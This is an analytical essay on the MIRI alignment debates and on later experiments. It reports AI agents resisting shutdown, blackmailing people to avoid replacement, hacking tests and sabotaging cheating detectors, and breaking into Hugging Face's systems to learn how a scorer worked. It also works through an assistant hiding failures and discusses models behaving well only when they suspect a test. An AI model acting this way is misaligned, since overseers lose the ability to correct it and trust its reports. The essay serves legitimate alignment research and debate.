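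Yudkowsky thought the danger came from the strength of the search, not from any humanlike drive. He asked people to imagine a broken time machine that produces whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no thoughts, but if killing its builders leads to more paperclips, it will produce the output that kills them. He also argued that the parts of an effective plan can't work against each other. Someone who pays five apples for an item, sells it for two oranges and trades the oranges for four apples has lost an apple, and will lose another each time they repeat the trades. Training that removes such losses, he argued, pushes a system toward acting as if it had one consistent set of preferences.

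The last step concerns corrigibility, a system's readiness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. Suppose a plan has a 90 percent chance of working if the AI stays on, but there is a 20 percent chance that the operators will switch it off. The plan then has a 72 percent chance of working, which rises back to 90 percent if the AI can disable the switch without risk. A search that ranks plans only by their chance of success will therefore rank disabling the switch higher, even if the AI has no hostility or fear of death.

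Ngo and Yudkowsky returned several times to the words "by default." Yudkowsky thought a safe planner was possible. He said that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would contain simple methods for building one, but that nobody would have time to discover them. He compared the problem to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Someone could do this on purpose, but a training method that finds a good driver of red cars will almost certainly have found a driver of blue cars too.

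### The laser

Soares suspected that part of this had not got across, so he wrote some notes on September 12. He asked Ngo to imagine a plan for a company that makes its owner rich almost every time anyone follows it. Soares argued that such a plan must include ways to detect and get around competitors and bad luck, whoever or whatever wrote it. He compared such plans to lasers, whose photons move in step.

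Soares compared a capable planner to a machine that must hit a small, distant target with a laser, refocusing the beam when fog scatters it and redirecting it when a mirror turns it aside. Operators who shut an AI down are like the fog, and operators who change its goal are like the mirrors. These operators want a machine that overcomes every fog and mirror except their own. Soares admitted that the comparison was getting strained, but Yudkowsky wrote "GOOD ANALOGY." He thought it showed that corrigibility conflicts with what makes a planner powerful, and isn't just a missing feature. He recalled a workshop where a roomful of people spent several days describing systems that would let someone switch them off, and others found a flaw in every one.

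One obvious fix is to give the AI a score for being shut down. Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong had examined this in *Corrigibility* (2015). If the score for shutdown is lower than the score for finishing the task, the AI has a reason to prevent shutdown. If it is higher, the AI has a reason to make the operators press the shutdown button. The designers can adjust the scores so that the AI is always indifferent to shutdown, but then it has no reason to keep the button working, or to put a button in any other AI it builds.

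Another fix, proposed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is to make the AI uncertain about what people want, so that it treats an attempt to switch it off as information about their wishes. Yudkowsky objects that the AI will defer only until it has learned everything it can from people, and that it will then stop deferring even if it still misunderstands what they want.

Soares's analogy shows that a system's ability to overcome obstacles will also work against its operators unless something makes the system treat them differently, but it doesn't show that this different treatment is hard to arrange. An aircraft's autopilot corrects for gusts but gives up control when the pilot pulls firmly on the stick, because its designers separated commands from disturbances. Yudkowsky could answer that an autopilot has no model of the pilot and cannot think of ways to keep the pilot's hands off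 the stick. The argument also assumes that the AI cares about results far enough ahead for a shutdown to matter, and that ordinary training produces this kind of AI before any other kind that is useful enough. Soares said he was trying to clarify the argument, not prove it.

### Whether the theory predicts anything

Ngo accepted much of this for AIs of unlimited ability, but he was asking about the first ones to pass the human level. He imagined a planner that works only on hypothetical situations, writing down a plan that would achieve a given goal without choosing its words to influence what happens. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system would be somewhat safer if anyone could build it, but said it would become the dangerous planner, with no other change, if its users described the real world to it as the hypothetical. Ngo then asked about an AI that spends 99 percent of its time on the problem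 and 1 percent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky said that in a system able to design tiny machines, 1 percent spent on how to kill the operators would be lethal.

In a conversation that MIRI's index dates to September 14, Ngo doubted that consequentialism was much use for predicting what an AI capable of a pivotal act would be like. He had already pointed out that people's goals, styles of reasoning and respect for rules vary a great deal with the culture they grow up in. He argued that if human-level general planners depart this far from the theory, slightly more capable AIs might too, in directions their trainers choose. Yudkowsky replied that humans are badly made planners and that planners depart less from the theory as they become more capable. His example was John von Neumann, who did not put all his intelligence into technical work but also understood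 utility functions and had political opinions.

Ngo thought Yudkowsky had made the same mistake when he debated recursive self-improvement with Hanson. Yudkowsky conceded that he might have missed something by answering only Hanson's objections. He also said that when people don't understand an abstraction, it can feel to them just as if someone else is trusting it too much. He compared people who propose new kinds of safe planner to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who answer each refutation with a more complicated design. In a later comment, Ngo wrote that most attempts at deep theories covering many domains are too vague even to be wrong. He added that expected utility, the mathematics behind Yudkowsky's argument, is well defined only in very limited artificial settings.

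Thermodynamics can rule out a perpetual motion machine because it lets an engineer calculate the most work an engine can do with a given amount of heat. Nobody can calculate from Yudkowsky's theory how good at planning an AI must be before it resists correction, so Ngo was right to ask what the theory had predicted. A theory that doesn't allow such calculations can still be right about a tendency, but it can't justify near-certainty about when that tendency will overcome training.

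A few days later, Soares tried to state Ngo's objection more sharply. Yudkowsky was confident about the distant future, when an AI is so capable that only its goal matters, but claimed to know little about the next few years. Soares thought Ngo was asking about the time between, when Yudkowsky expected an AI to become "scary" at a fairly distinct moment and then be able to overpower everyone else. Ngo's questions about half-scary systems had not tested this expectation, because Yudkowsky could always allow that such systems might exist for a while.

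Tallinn described Yudkowsky's view as a pit that any AI will fall into if it gets close enough to the edge. Yudkowsky agreed about AIs well above von Neumann's level but was less sure how far below that level the edge might be. Tallinn also defended rules, saying that people prefer colleagues who follow them because such colleagues are easier to trust, and accept that less gets done as a result.

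Tallinn asked how an AI would go from plotting openly to hiding its plots. Yudkowsky thought an AI would probably plot openly for a while before realizing it should hide this. It would then notice that its operators were drawing unwelcome conclusions from its behavior, and the plots would vanish from view. With much better tools for reading its thoughts, the operators might catch it considering how to make those thoughts look harmless. This is one of the few places in the logs where he described something people could look for in advance.

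### Narrow AI first

In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo presented his own case on September 25. He began with chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and protein folding, which AI had mastered with far less generality than people had expected it to need. He expected AI to surpass people in the same way at programming, much other office work and many kinds of scientific research, while remaining far from AGI. Yudkowsky objected to the idea that a narrow system could design the tiny machines he thought a pivotal act might need, though he did not object to superhuman mathematics.

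Ngo saw no sharp line between memorizing patterns and understanding. He argued that a network has to represent patterns more abstractly to store more of them, and that if the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of that world. He said he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before the GPT models appeared. Yudkowsky agreed that networks could learn this way, but did not accept that the GPT design could reach a human depth of understanding by doing so.

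Like Christiano, Ngo thought that chimpanzees' intelligence was not aimed at technology. He credited humans' success to bigger brains, a rich culture, and small changes in motivation and attention, such as infants' interest in language and imitation. He claimed that a species no more intelligent than chimpanzees, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as they are to physical survival, would be superhuman at science. Likewise, he thought an AI that had learned only to answer questions would have about as much trouble acting in the world as chimpanzees have doing science.

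Barnes did not find this intuitive. She thought that predicting the world probably has much more in common with influencing it than surviving among chimpanzees has with doing science. Later developments support her on this point. Companies turned language models that had mostly learned to predict text into agents that write and run software, which took additional training but not a fundamentally different kind of system.

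Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on October 4, when they argued about shallow and deep thinking. Ngo expected narrow AI to do research better than an unintelligent person before AGI exists. Such a person already has the core of generality that Yudkowsky thought chimpanzees lacked, and has a brain much like Einstein's. Ngo said it would therefore be surprising if the limit of narrow AI fell in the small gap between the two. Yudkowsky answered that the limit was probably below the unintelligent person, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

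Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed to talk about people at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Ngo suggested giving such people an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's on questions such as what happens to a price when supply increases. Yudkowsky said the comparison was unfair because GPT-3 had read far more. He thought GPT-3 could be superhuman at rearranging other people's sentences, but that this had no more to do with scientific talent than a calculator's arithmetic does. Ngo asked about a later model that could hold its own in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky said a model could do that without being able to do science, if it had found its points on the internet. He would have judged good new arguments differently, but Ngo wasn't sure that most professors had produced any.

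Today's chatbots would easily pass the textbook test, and they can sustain the debate, but given how Yudkowsky answered, neither result proves him wrong. His guess that narrow learning would stall below the 10th percentile has held up much less well, since AI has won Olympiad gold, unless reasoning models count as the deeper kind of system he was waiting for. Soares said during the break that the disagreement was about how useful the shallow methods would become before anything dangerous happened. So far they have become a good deal more useful than Yudkowsky expected.

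### Bounded tasks

Much of Ngo's optimism depended on how developers would train AI. He expected them to combine learning from existing data such as text and video, reinforcement learning on bounded tasks, and open-ended reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for reaching long-term goals in rich environments. Most of his probability of catastrophe came from open-ended reinforcement learning. He thought it was far off because real-world feedback on long-term goals is slow and he expected rich artificial environments to be hard to build.

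Until then, Ngo argued, agents might lack abilities that their training had never rewarded. For example, an agent might run experiments well for hours or days but forget what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky considered deliberately limiting agents in this way an obvious but insufficient precaution. He recalled a language model trained on sequences of a few hundred tokens that could then handle several thousand. He also expected harder environments to be easy to make, because posing a difficult problem takes less effort than solving it. He thought any safety in Ngo's proposal came from the bounded tasks, not from human feedback.

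By METR's measurements, the best models in 2026 were at about Ngo's limit of hours or days. But developers have been working to remove that limit, since customers will pay more for an agent that can finish longer jobs. An agent may well stay bounded if its tasks stay short, but Ngo doesn't give companies a reason to keep them short.

### What governments might do

Ngo also hoped that governments would act, but he left the connection with the rest of his case implicit. Issa Rice, who summarized the logs on a personal wiki, reconstructed it as the argument that slow progress toward AGI would leave more time, during which narrow AI would provide examples of misalignment alarming enough to make the United States and China act.

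Ngo ranked possible measures by how much competent effort they would require, though he called his guesses wild speculation. He guessed that keeping any other country from leading in AI would take the two countries about as much effort as banning chemical and biological weapons took. Enforcing a ban on AIs above some level of autonomy would be comparable to the fight against climate change, and a joint AGI project to the Apollo program, which cost $156 billion in 2019 dollars. He had been surprised to read that Kennedy offered the Soviet Union a joint Moon mission and that Khrushchev reportedly came close to accepting.

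Yudkowsky called the comparison with chemical weapons "wholly false." He said people loathed those weapons and nobody made a fortune from the equipment, whereas a ban on AI would make friendly countries close profitable chip factories while the United States and China went ahead. He thought a ban would take an effort closer to the First World War, with credible threats of force against former allies. He also found it strange that Ngo rated the joint project hardest, because only two governments would have to agree to it.

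Shulman agreed that AI would be much harder to ban than chemical weapons, and added that the Soviet Union had built the largest biological weapons program in history after signing a ban on such weapons. But he pointed out that the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, including one Dutch company, ASML, whose best machines have more than 100,000 parts. Yudkowsky said this changed his view somewhat, though he doubted that control would last once other countries began to copy the supply chain. Shulman estimated that if ASML and its suppliers disappeared, the rest of the world would not replace them within two years but would within ten, and Yudkowsky found that reasonable.

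Governments have since tried part of this. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan adopted related controls in 2023, without any military threats. This shows allies will give up some sales, but is much weaker evidence that they would close their own industries. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced type of machine, with help from the company's former engineers, but had not yet made working chips with it, which fits Shulman's estimate fairly well.

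Ngo expected governments to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into Covid-19, and possibly as much as into climate change. At the end of his document he decided that even this was too little to justify his initial optimism. He now thought the risk was higher, although Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism had convinced him less than he had expected.

### What AI agents have done since 2025

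Some AI agents now behave as Yudkowsky argued a planner would. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when the instructions told them not to. The highest rate of interference, under one set of conditions, was 97 percent. Because the tasks were so simple, the models did not need an ambitious goal to act this way.

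*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models in simulated jobs at fictional companies. Models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid being replaced or reach their goal. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and said they knew of no such case in real use. Many of the models explained their reasoning in plain words, which resembles the open plotting that Yudkowsky thought more likely than not.

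In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and their main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test's scorer worked. The incident doesn't fully fit either man's view. Giving the agents a bounded task did not limit the means they used, which is what Yudkowsky would expect. But their apparent purpose went no further than the test, with no sign of the far-reaching ambitions his argument is about. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Yudkowsky had predicted less caution from an AI's operators.

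Other evidence suggests that such behavior depends on instructions and training, as Ngo would expect. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, repeated an earlier Palisade test and found that resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Palisade's later tests still found some resistance under clearer instructions. Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, though part of the drop may have come from the model noticing more often that it was in a test.

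An experiment could test the two views against each other by holding skill constant and varying the training. Developers would train two agents to be equally good at long tasks, rewarding one only for short, bounded work and the other for long-term results, and give both the same obedience training. They would then clearly order both agents to stop partway through a job. Ngo's view predicts that the agent with bounded training will stop much more reliably. Yudkowsky's view predicts that both will resist more as they get better at planning, regardless of the length of their training tasks.

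But good behavior in the test would not convince Yudkowsky, since he expects a capable planner to recognize a test and behave well until it no longer has to. He would find it harder to dismiss an AI that spent months on real projects designing the kind of molecular machinery he had in mind, and let its operators repeatedly change its goals during that work.

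## Shah and Yudkowsky on whether alignment generalizes as far as capability

Rohin Shah, who argued with Yudkowsky in the last of the conversations, accepted most of what Yudkowsky had told Ngo about planners, including that their search for ways around obstacles could be deadly. But he thought the search was frightening only if it served a bad goal, and he saw a fair chance that training would produce a good enough goal without much extra effort.

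Yudkowsky thought this very unlikely because of how he expected training to generalize. He claimed that a system trained to be both capable and well behaved will, in a sufficiently new situation, keep its abilities more reliably than its good behavior. He gave the reason most plainly a few months later, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, so training corrects the belief, and it corrects bad reasoning in the same way. But nothing comparable corrects an aim, because two aims that lead to the same behavior throughout training earn the same score, however different their results would be elsewhere.

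### Training on safe tasks

On November 6, 2021, Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody can train an AI directly on the tasks that matter most. If developers asked for a billion designs for microscopic machines and marked the lethal ones as bad, the first lethal design would kill the people marking them. Developers would have to train the AI on tasks where it is too weak to do damage or fool its raters, and hope that its good behavior carries over to the tasks that matter most. Shah suggested training an AI to answer emails and social media posts, with users saying which replies they like. He didn't strongly believe that this was safe, but he thought the AI might learn what people want just by training on such tasks.

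Yudkowsky objected that designing the machines is very different from answering email. Shah replied that Yudkowsky would reject the same argument about capabilities, since a robot trained only on blue cars can still drive red ones. Yudkowsky agreed that some things generalize a long way, as humans did when they went from the savanna into space. But he expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail," because accepting correction gets in the way of nearly any plan.

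Soares added the next day that training constantly teaches ways of thinking that work in many domains, because they are useful in every problem an AI faces, whereas the particular values people want are not part of those problems. Shah answered that a lot of human values are latent in the internet text that language models learn to predict. This is a good reply to the worry that an AI won't know what people value, but Soares thought the hard part was making a powerful AI care about any chosen target, which knowing the target does not guarantee.

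### Plans that Shah thought could be safe

Shah thought some precautions would raise the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal, without solving it. One, which Ngo had also raised, is to have an AI write plans and leave people to carry them out. To kill everyone, a plan would have to be too complicated for the people following it to see what it would do, and Shah thought AI might be able to help with a pivotal act before it could write such a plan. Yudkowsky thought a plan for a pivotal act would already be that complicated, and gave the example of megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which no human could check.

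Shah had also understood Yudkowsky to mean that any plan for building such machines is dangerous, whoever writes it. So he asked whether a person with enhanced intelligence could write a plan to help an alien civilization while accepting the aliens' corrections. Soares said he could write such a plan but wouldn't want to, and Yudkowsky said much the same about the Babyeaters, aliens from one of his stories who eat their young. Shah concluded that a plan from a well-motivated planner could be safe. Soares agreed that an AI that only wrote plans for reaching a given goal in a correctable way would mostly solve the problem, but thought building one was the hard part.

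On November 13 Shah suggested debate as a way to get plans that people can judge. Two copies of an AI would propose answers and argue, a person would pick the better answer, and training would reward the winner. Developers would begin with theorems and factual questions, move on to whether a minimum wage is a good idea, and eventually ask for the next step in a pivotal act. Yudkowsky asked what the judges would do if each copy called the other's plan murderous. His main objection was that a plain transformer trained on text would not learn to reason like a smart engineer before the world ended.

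That objection looks weaker now that reasoning models spend longer on harder problems, as Shah had expected future models to do. Their success shows that the debaters could be capable enough, but not that they would be honest.

Yudkowsky compared optimists to alchemists who hope for a metal as shiny as gold, as hard as steel and as quick to heal as flesh, without asking whether one material can be all three. In MIRI's March 2022 question session, Shah said that he instead reasons from what training selects for. He cited OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. People had listed the abilities it would need, such as planning at several levels and coordinating with teammates, and doubted that one program could have them all, but a standard training method was enough. This is a fair example of properties coming together more easily than people expected. But all those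 abilities help win the game, so the score rewarded them everywhere, whereas raters reward good behavior only where they can see it.

### Why the aim would be wrong

On November 14 Shah complained that Yudkowsky's argument was circular. When Shah asked why an AI would have a bad goal, he often got an explanation of how an AI with a bad goal would pursue it. A week earlier, in what he called an uncharitable version of his view, he had wondered whether Yudkowsky and Soares assumed the worst wherever they lacked proof of safety. Yudkowsky had replied that surprises are mostly bad when people work with powerful forces, and that engineers who misunderstand their rocket, for example, don't find that it comes back with fewer scratches than expected.

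The conversation stopped there until February 21, 2022, when Yudkowsky returned to Shah's question because he was unhappy to leave it unanswered. He argued that evolution selected our ancestors very strictly for passing on their genes, but produced people who like food and sex, use contraception, and build Moon rockets, and who don't try to maximize their number of descendants. Training an AI on a precise measure, he said, can likewise lead it to pursue things that merely went along with a high score during training.

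The other reason is that human ratings contain systematic errors. An AI that learned exactly what produces the ratings would learn that manipulating people raises them, so he thought that even learning perfectly from the ratings would be fatal.

An AI could therefore go wrong by learning the raters' standard badly or by learning it too well. Neither reason rules out the AI learning what the raters meant. Shah had said that an AGI would already understand the concepts people use, and he didn't think it would be shocking if training connected its behavior to the right ones.

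### One assistant, two accounts

Suppose a company trains an assistant on human approval. When the assistant fails at a task, it can admit the failure or hide it. Admitting it gets an average rating of 3 out of 10. Hiding it gets 10 if the user doesn't notice and 0 if the user does. Users notice 90 percent of hidden failures in short answers, so hiding averages 1 and training favors admission. The company then gives the assistant month-long software projects. Customers read only the final report and notice half of the hidden failures, so hiding would now average 5, more than admission does.

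Yudkowsky argues that the assistant's skill carries over because it has been corrected all along when its programs didn't run, but that its honesty may not. An assistant that cares about honesty and one that cares about ratings would both have admitted their failures during training, so their ratings would not have distinguished them. The one that cares about ratings will start hiding failures once it understands its customers well enough to see that doing so will raise its ratings.

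On Shah's account, the assistant has read enough to know the difference between helping and seeming to help, and training on many rated examples may have made its behavior depend on that difference. The company can also try the assistant on week-long projects first, use other AIs to check the work for hidden failures, and retrain it when they find any. Shah did not accept that developers can learn almost nothing about stronger systems from weaker ones. Yudkowsky granted that early failures teach something, but he compared them to the Dartmouth project of the 1950s, whose organizers hoped to make great progress on AI in a summer. Researchers learned from its failure that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to solve it.

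### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares imagined a laboratory that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI follows instructions, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions well, so the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then it becomes general enough to master physics and biotechnology, and it is no longer willing to be shut down. Soares called this a "sharp left turn." He compared general ability to a well that many kinds of training push an AI into, and said that no similar well pulls its goals toward what people want. He said the turn doesn't require an AI that rewrites itself, only something like the generality that humans have and chimpanzees lack.

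Soares said in advance that he wouldn't count a language model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view. He might change his mind if AI passed certain ability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He couldn't specify these thresholds but hoped to recognize them when he saw them. He admitted that, on his view, skeptics would probably stay skeptical until it was too late. He may be right, but this gives skeptics little way to test his view.

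Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, separated the essay into the claims that abilities generalize to many domains, perhaps all at once or in a sudden jump, that existing alignment methods stop working, and that people fail to intervene. Separating these claims is useful because the danger doesn't depend on the jump. If abilities spread gradually but people can't tell that the methods have stopped working, the outcome may be the same.

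Quintin Pope criticized the comparison with humans in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution changed genes slowly and did not control the much faster process by which people learned within their lifetimes and passed on what they learned through culture. Pope argued that AI developers control the fast learning directly, so they should not expect the same kind of break. His argument is a good reason not to rely heavily on a single example, but it will weaken if agents learn most of what they know on the job, outside training.

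*Sharp Left Turn*, a later review, complained that many readers had missed the mechanism Soares described and remembered only a claim that capability had so far outrun alignment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) raised a similar worry with less certainty. It argued that without substantial effort to prevent it, AGIs could learn goals that generalize beyond their training and conflict with human interests.

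### Experiments on how behavior spreads

In the log, Yudkowsky hoped that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, could train a model to recognize violence in GPT-3's outputs, then test it on a different kind of text to see what it had actually learned. Since 2025, researchers have run many similar experiments, usually by training a model on a narrow task and testing it on others.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. When asked unrelated questions, the model sometimes praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice. It did so about 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and about 6 percent on a broader set, while the original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for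 insecure code for a class.

Yudkowsky can point out that a little narrow training made the model behave badly in areas the training didn't cover, while it could still write code. But the result also supports Shah's guess about concepts. The model apparently treated deceiving a user as part of a general kind of badness, and training on the same code with an innocent purpose did not have that effect. OpenAI researchers later found that only about 120 good examples were enough to bring a model like this back to normal.

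Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) came closer to the example of the assistant. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. In 12 percent of runs of one test, it sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. Ordinary approval training on chats then made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's claim, because the good behavior didn't spread beyond the setting where raters had trained it. But the researchers also found a simple remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated nearly every time, but its other misbehavior fell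 by 75 to 90 percent.

Shah's side can cite Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), which reported on attempts to stop the kind of blackmail and sabotage seen in its simulated companies. Training on good behavior in similar scenarios reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example answers also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to 3 percent. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked about as well with far less data, although the model itself faced no dilemma in those examples. The good behavior carried over to a new role, but the model was too weak to do what Yudkowsky fears.

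Anthropic blamed the blackmail largely on internet text that portrays AI as evil. Branwen had raised this possibility in a comment on the log, arguing that a model trained to imitate text also learns to imitate the treacherous AIs described in it, so discussing the danger makes it slightly more likely. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small models from scratch. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it. Developers can therefore influence an AI's aims through its training text, but some of those aims come from text the developers did not consider.

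### Whether newer models behave better

Laboratories mostly report that alignment is improving. OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 was deceptive in 2.1 percent of its reasoning responses on typical ChatGPT conversations, compared with 4.8 percent for its predecessor, o3. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model on nearly every measure, but also as probably its greatest alignment risk so far, because it was more capable and people would trust it with harder work. But three months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI has since shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

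Some of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they suspect a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. Yudkowsky would expect this, although the model still behaved better than his argument predicts a much more capable one would.

A model can also misbehave less often per step but in a larger share of its jobs, if the jobs get longer. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of misbehaving at each step will misbehave at least once in about 10 percent of hundred-step jobs. One that is five times better behaved but works for 2,000 steps will do so in about 33 percent of its jobs. To keep the risk per job constant, developers have to halve the rate per step each time the length of a job doubles, which recent measurements put at about every four months. OpenAI's figures for o3 and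 GPT-5, released less than four months apart, show a drop of slightly more than half. But those figures come from ordinary conversations, and no laboratory has published a comparable series for agents working alone.

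## MIRI's assessment of prosaic alignment and interpretability research

Shah's hopes depended on better ways to supervise AI and check its work. Most such research is prosaic alignment, which tries to align AI built by scaling up current deep-learning methods, without new principles of intelligence. Yudkowsky had already assessed such work in early September 2021, in a chat with mostly anonymous guests that MIRI published in November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He named a few people whose work he respected and described the rest of the field as a "vast desert" of work that seemed to him mostly fake, pointless or predictable.

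### The verdict

Yudkowsky blamed incentives. He said that researchers like projects they know will succeed and end in a paper, and that this preference excludes real research from the start. He thought more money would only buy more low-quality work. His own institute had done no better, and it announced in December 2020 that the research it began in 2017 had largely failed.

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but that ten more people like him might make progress. He credited Jessica Taylor, formerly of MIRI, with the useful idea of quantilization, in which an AI picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions a person might take, instead of looking for the single best one.

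Soares put numbers on a similar outlook that month in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy had estimated a 5 percent chance that AI seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities that people will be able to build such AI, that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and that the unsafe ones will disempower humanity. Soares gave these steps 85, 95 and 95 percent, for a product of 77 percent. He suspected that Carlsmith's method lowers the answer, since even odds on each of six steps give 1 in 64. But Soares's guesses for a six-step version came to 69 percent, so the method explains little of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

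Soares did not think alignment had to be extraordinarily hard. It only had to take longer than the time between the first AGI and somebody's deployment of an unsafe one. Carlsmith expected researchers to have years with systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem, and better AI tools to help them as they went. (In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.)

Christiano gave a sharper reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that many alignment projects avoid the key difficulties and that the first attempt with a sufficiently dangerous AI has to succeed. But he thought Yudkowsky repeatedly went from this to claiming that nobody can learn anything from experiments beforehand. He also gave little weight to MIRI's own failures, because he thought MIRI would fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve. This is a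 strong objection to Yudkowsky's confidence, though it doesn't show that the problem is easier than Yudkowsky thought.

### What Yudkowsky still recommended

Yudkowsky had no promising idea of his own, so he wanted people to prepare for a favorable surprise, which he called a miracle. The preparations listed in MIRI's summary are building the capacity for large, closed alignment experiments, encouraging secrecy in general, and finding more exceptional researchers.

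Yudkowsky favored secrecy because he thought AI researchers were using up the shared time left before AGI. In his view, each step from a quiet result to a demonstration, a paper, the code and finally the trained model uses up more of that time and brings the researchers more prestige. He wanted DeepMind to let researchers work in small sealed groups and still win promotion. He thought an idea known to all 150 people in a company would inevitably leak.

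Laboratories became more secretive, but this gained less time than Yudkowsky might have hoped. OpenAI released o1 without explaining how it had trained the model, and four months later DeepSeek published a method for building reasoning models. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether an alignment method works, which is a serious problem if researchers are as prone to fooling themselves as Yudkowsky believed.

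### Human feedback and amplification

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a network's outputs, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the first network to get high scores from the second. Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues demonstrated the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

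Yudkowsky doubted that good behavior produced by this method would survive a large increase in ability, an objection he later raised with Shah too. He gave the example of a young AI that has learned to say that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts, and expected it to work out the right answer anyway once it became far more capable. Christiano agreed that no reward signal is safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximize. But he saw no need for a single large jump in ability, since developers can keep training the AI as it improves, with a reward signal that improves alongside it.

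In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings. The model had learned from users' liking for praise, as MIRI would expect, and people noticed and corrected the problem, as Christiano would expect. But flattery is easy to notice, and MIRI's concern is about errors that raters can't see.

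Christiano proposed to address those errors by helping the raters. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with several copies of an AI, each handling part of it. Developers then train a new AI to produce the whole team's answer directly, give the person copies of the new AI, and repeat. With ten copies per round, three rounds can produce an AI whose single quick reply combines a thousand small answers.

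Yudkowsky objected that the quick version would not be a faithful copy, because gradient descent is imperfect. For example, if an answer depends on a thousand smaller ones that are each independently right 99.9 percent of the time, they are all right only 37 percent of the time. He also said that nobody had explained how thoughts that people can check add up to a design that they can't check but can trust, and he thought the approach was far too slow. Soares expected that a system composed of obedient parts would be neither very capable nor obedient.

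Christiano's best answer is that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. If checkers catch nine out of ten errors in the example, the chance that everything is right rises from 37 percent to about 90 percent. But he also noted that some bad actions may have no recognizable consequences for years, and checkers would not catch those.

### Eliciting what a model knows

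Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* in December 2021. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of a camera. The AI might predict this because it understands how the theft works, while the people watching see nothing wrong. The researchers wanted to train a "reporter," an addition to the AI that answers questions using what the AI knows.

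They would train the reporter on cases where people know the truth. But in those cases, a reporter that reports what the AI believes gives the same answers as one that reports what a person would conclude from the cameras, so training can't select for the first. The two differ only when the cameras are wrong, which is when the answer matters. Christiano added that the AI may already contain a good model of human judgment, so the second kind of reporter could be easier to learn.

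In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares raised two objections. An AI might gain its most dangerous abilities by learning on its own, outside the training that developers control. It might also develop concepts that the reporter can't interpret. A reporter that could interpret them would have to be very capable itself, and someone would have to ensure that it was honest. Soares presented these objections as replies to an imaginary researcher and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the proposals.

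Christiano thought his report had addressed the difficulties more directly than Yudkowsky had. By his count, it described at least ten difficulties as severe as the twenty or so technical ones in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, and about half of the ten were new. He chose to work on cases where almost everything goes wrong, but expected much of the chance of survival to come from easier cases.

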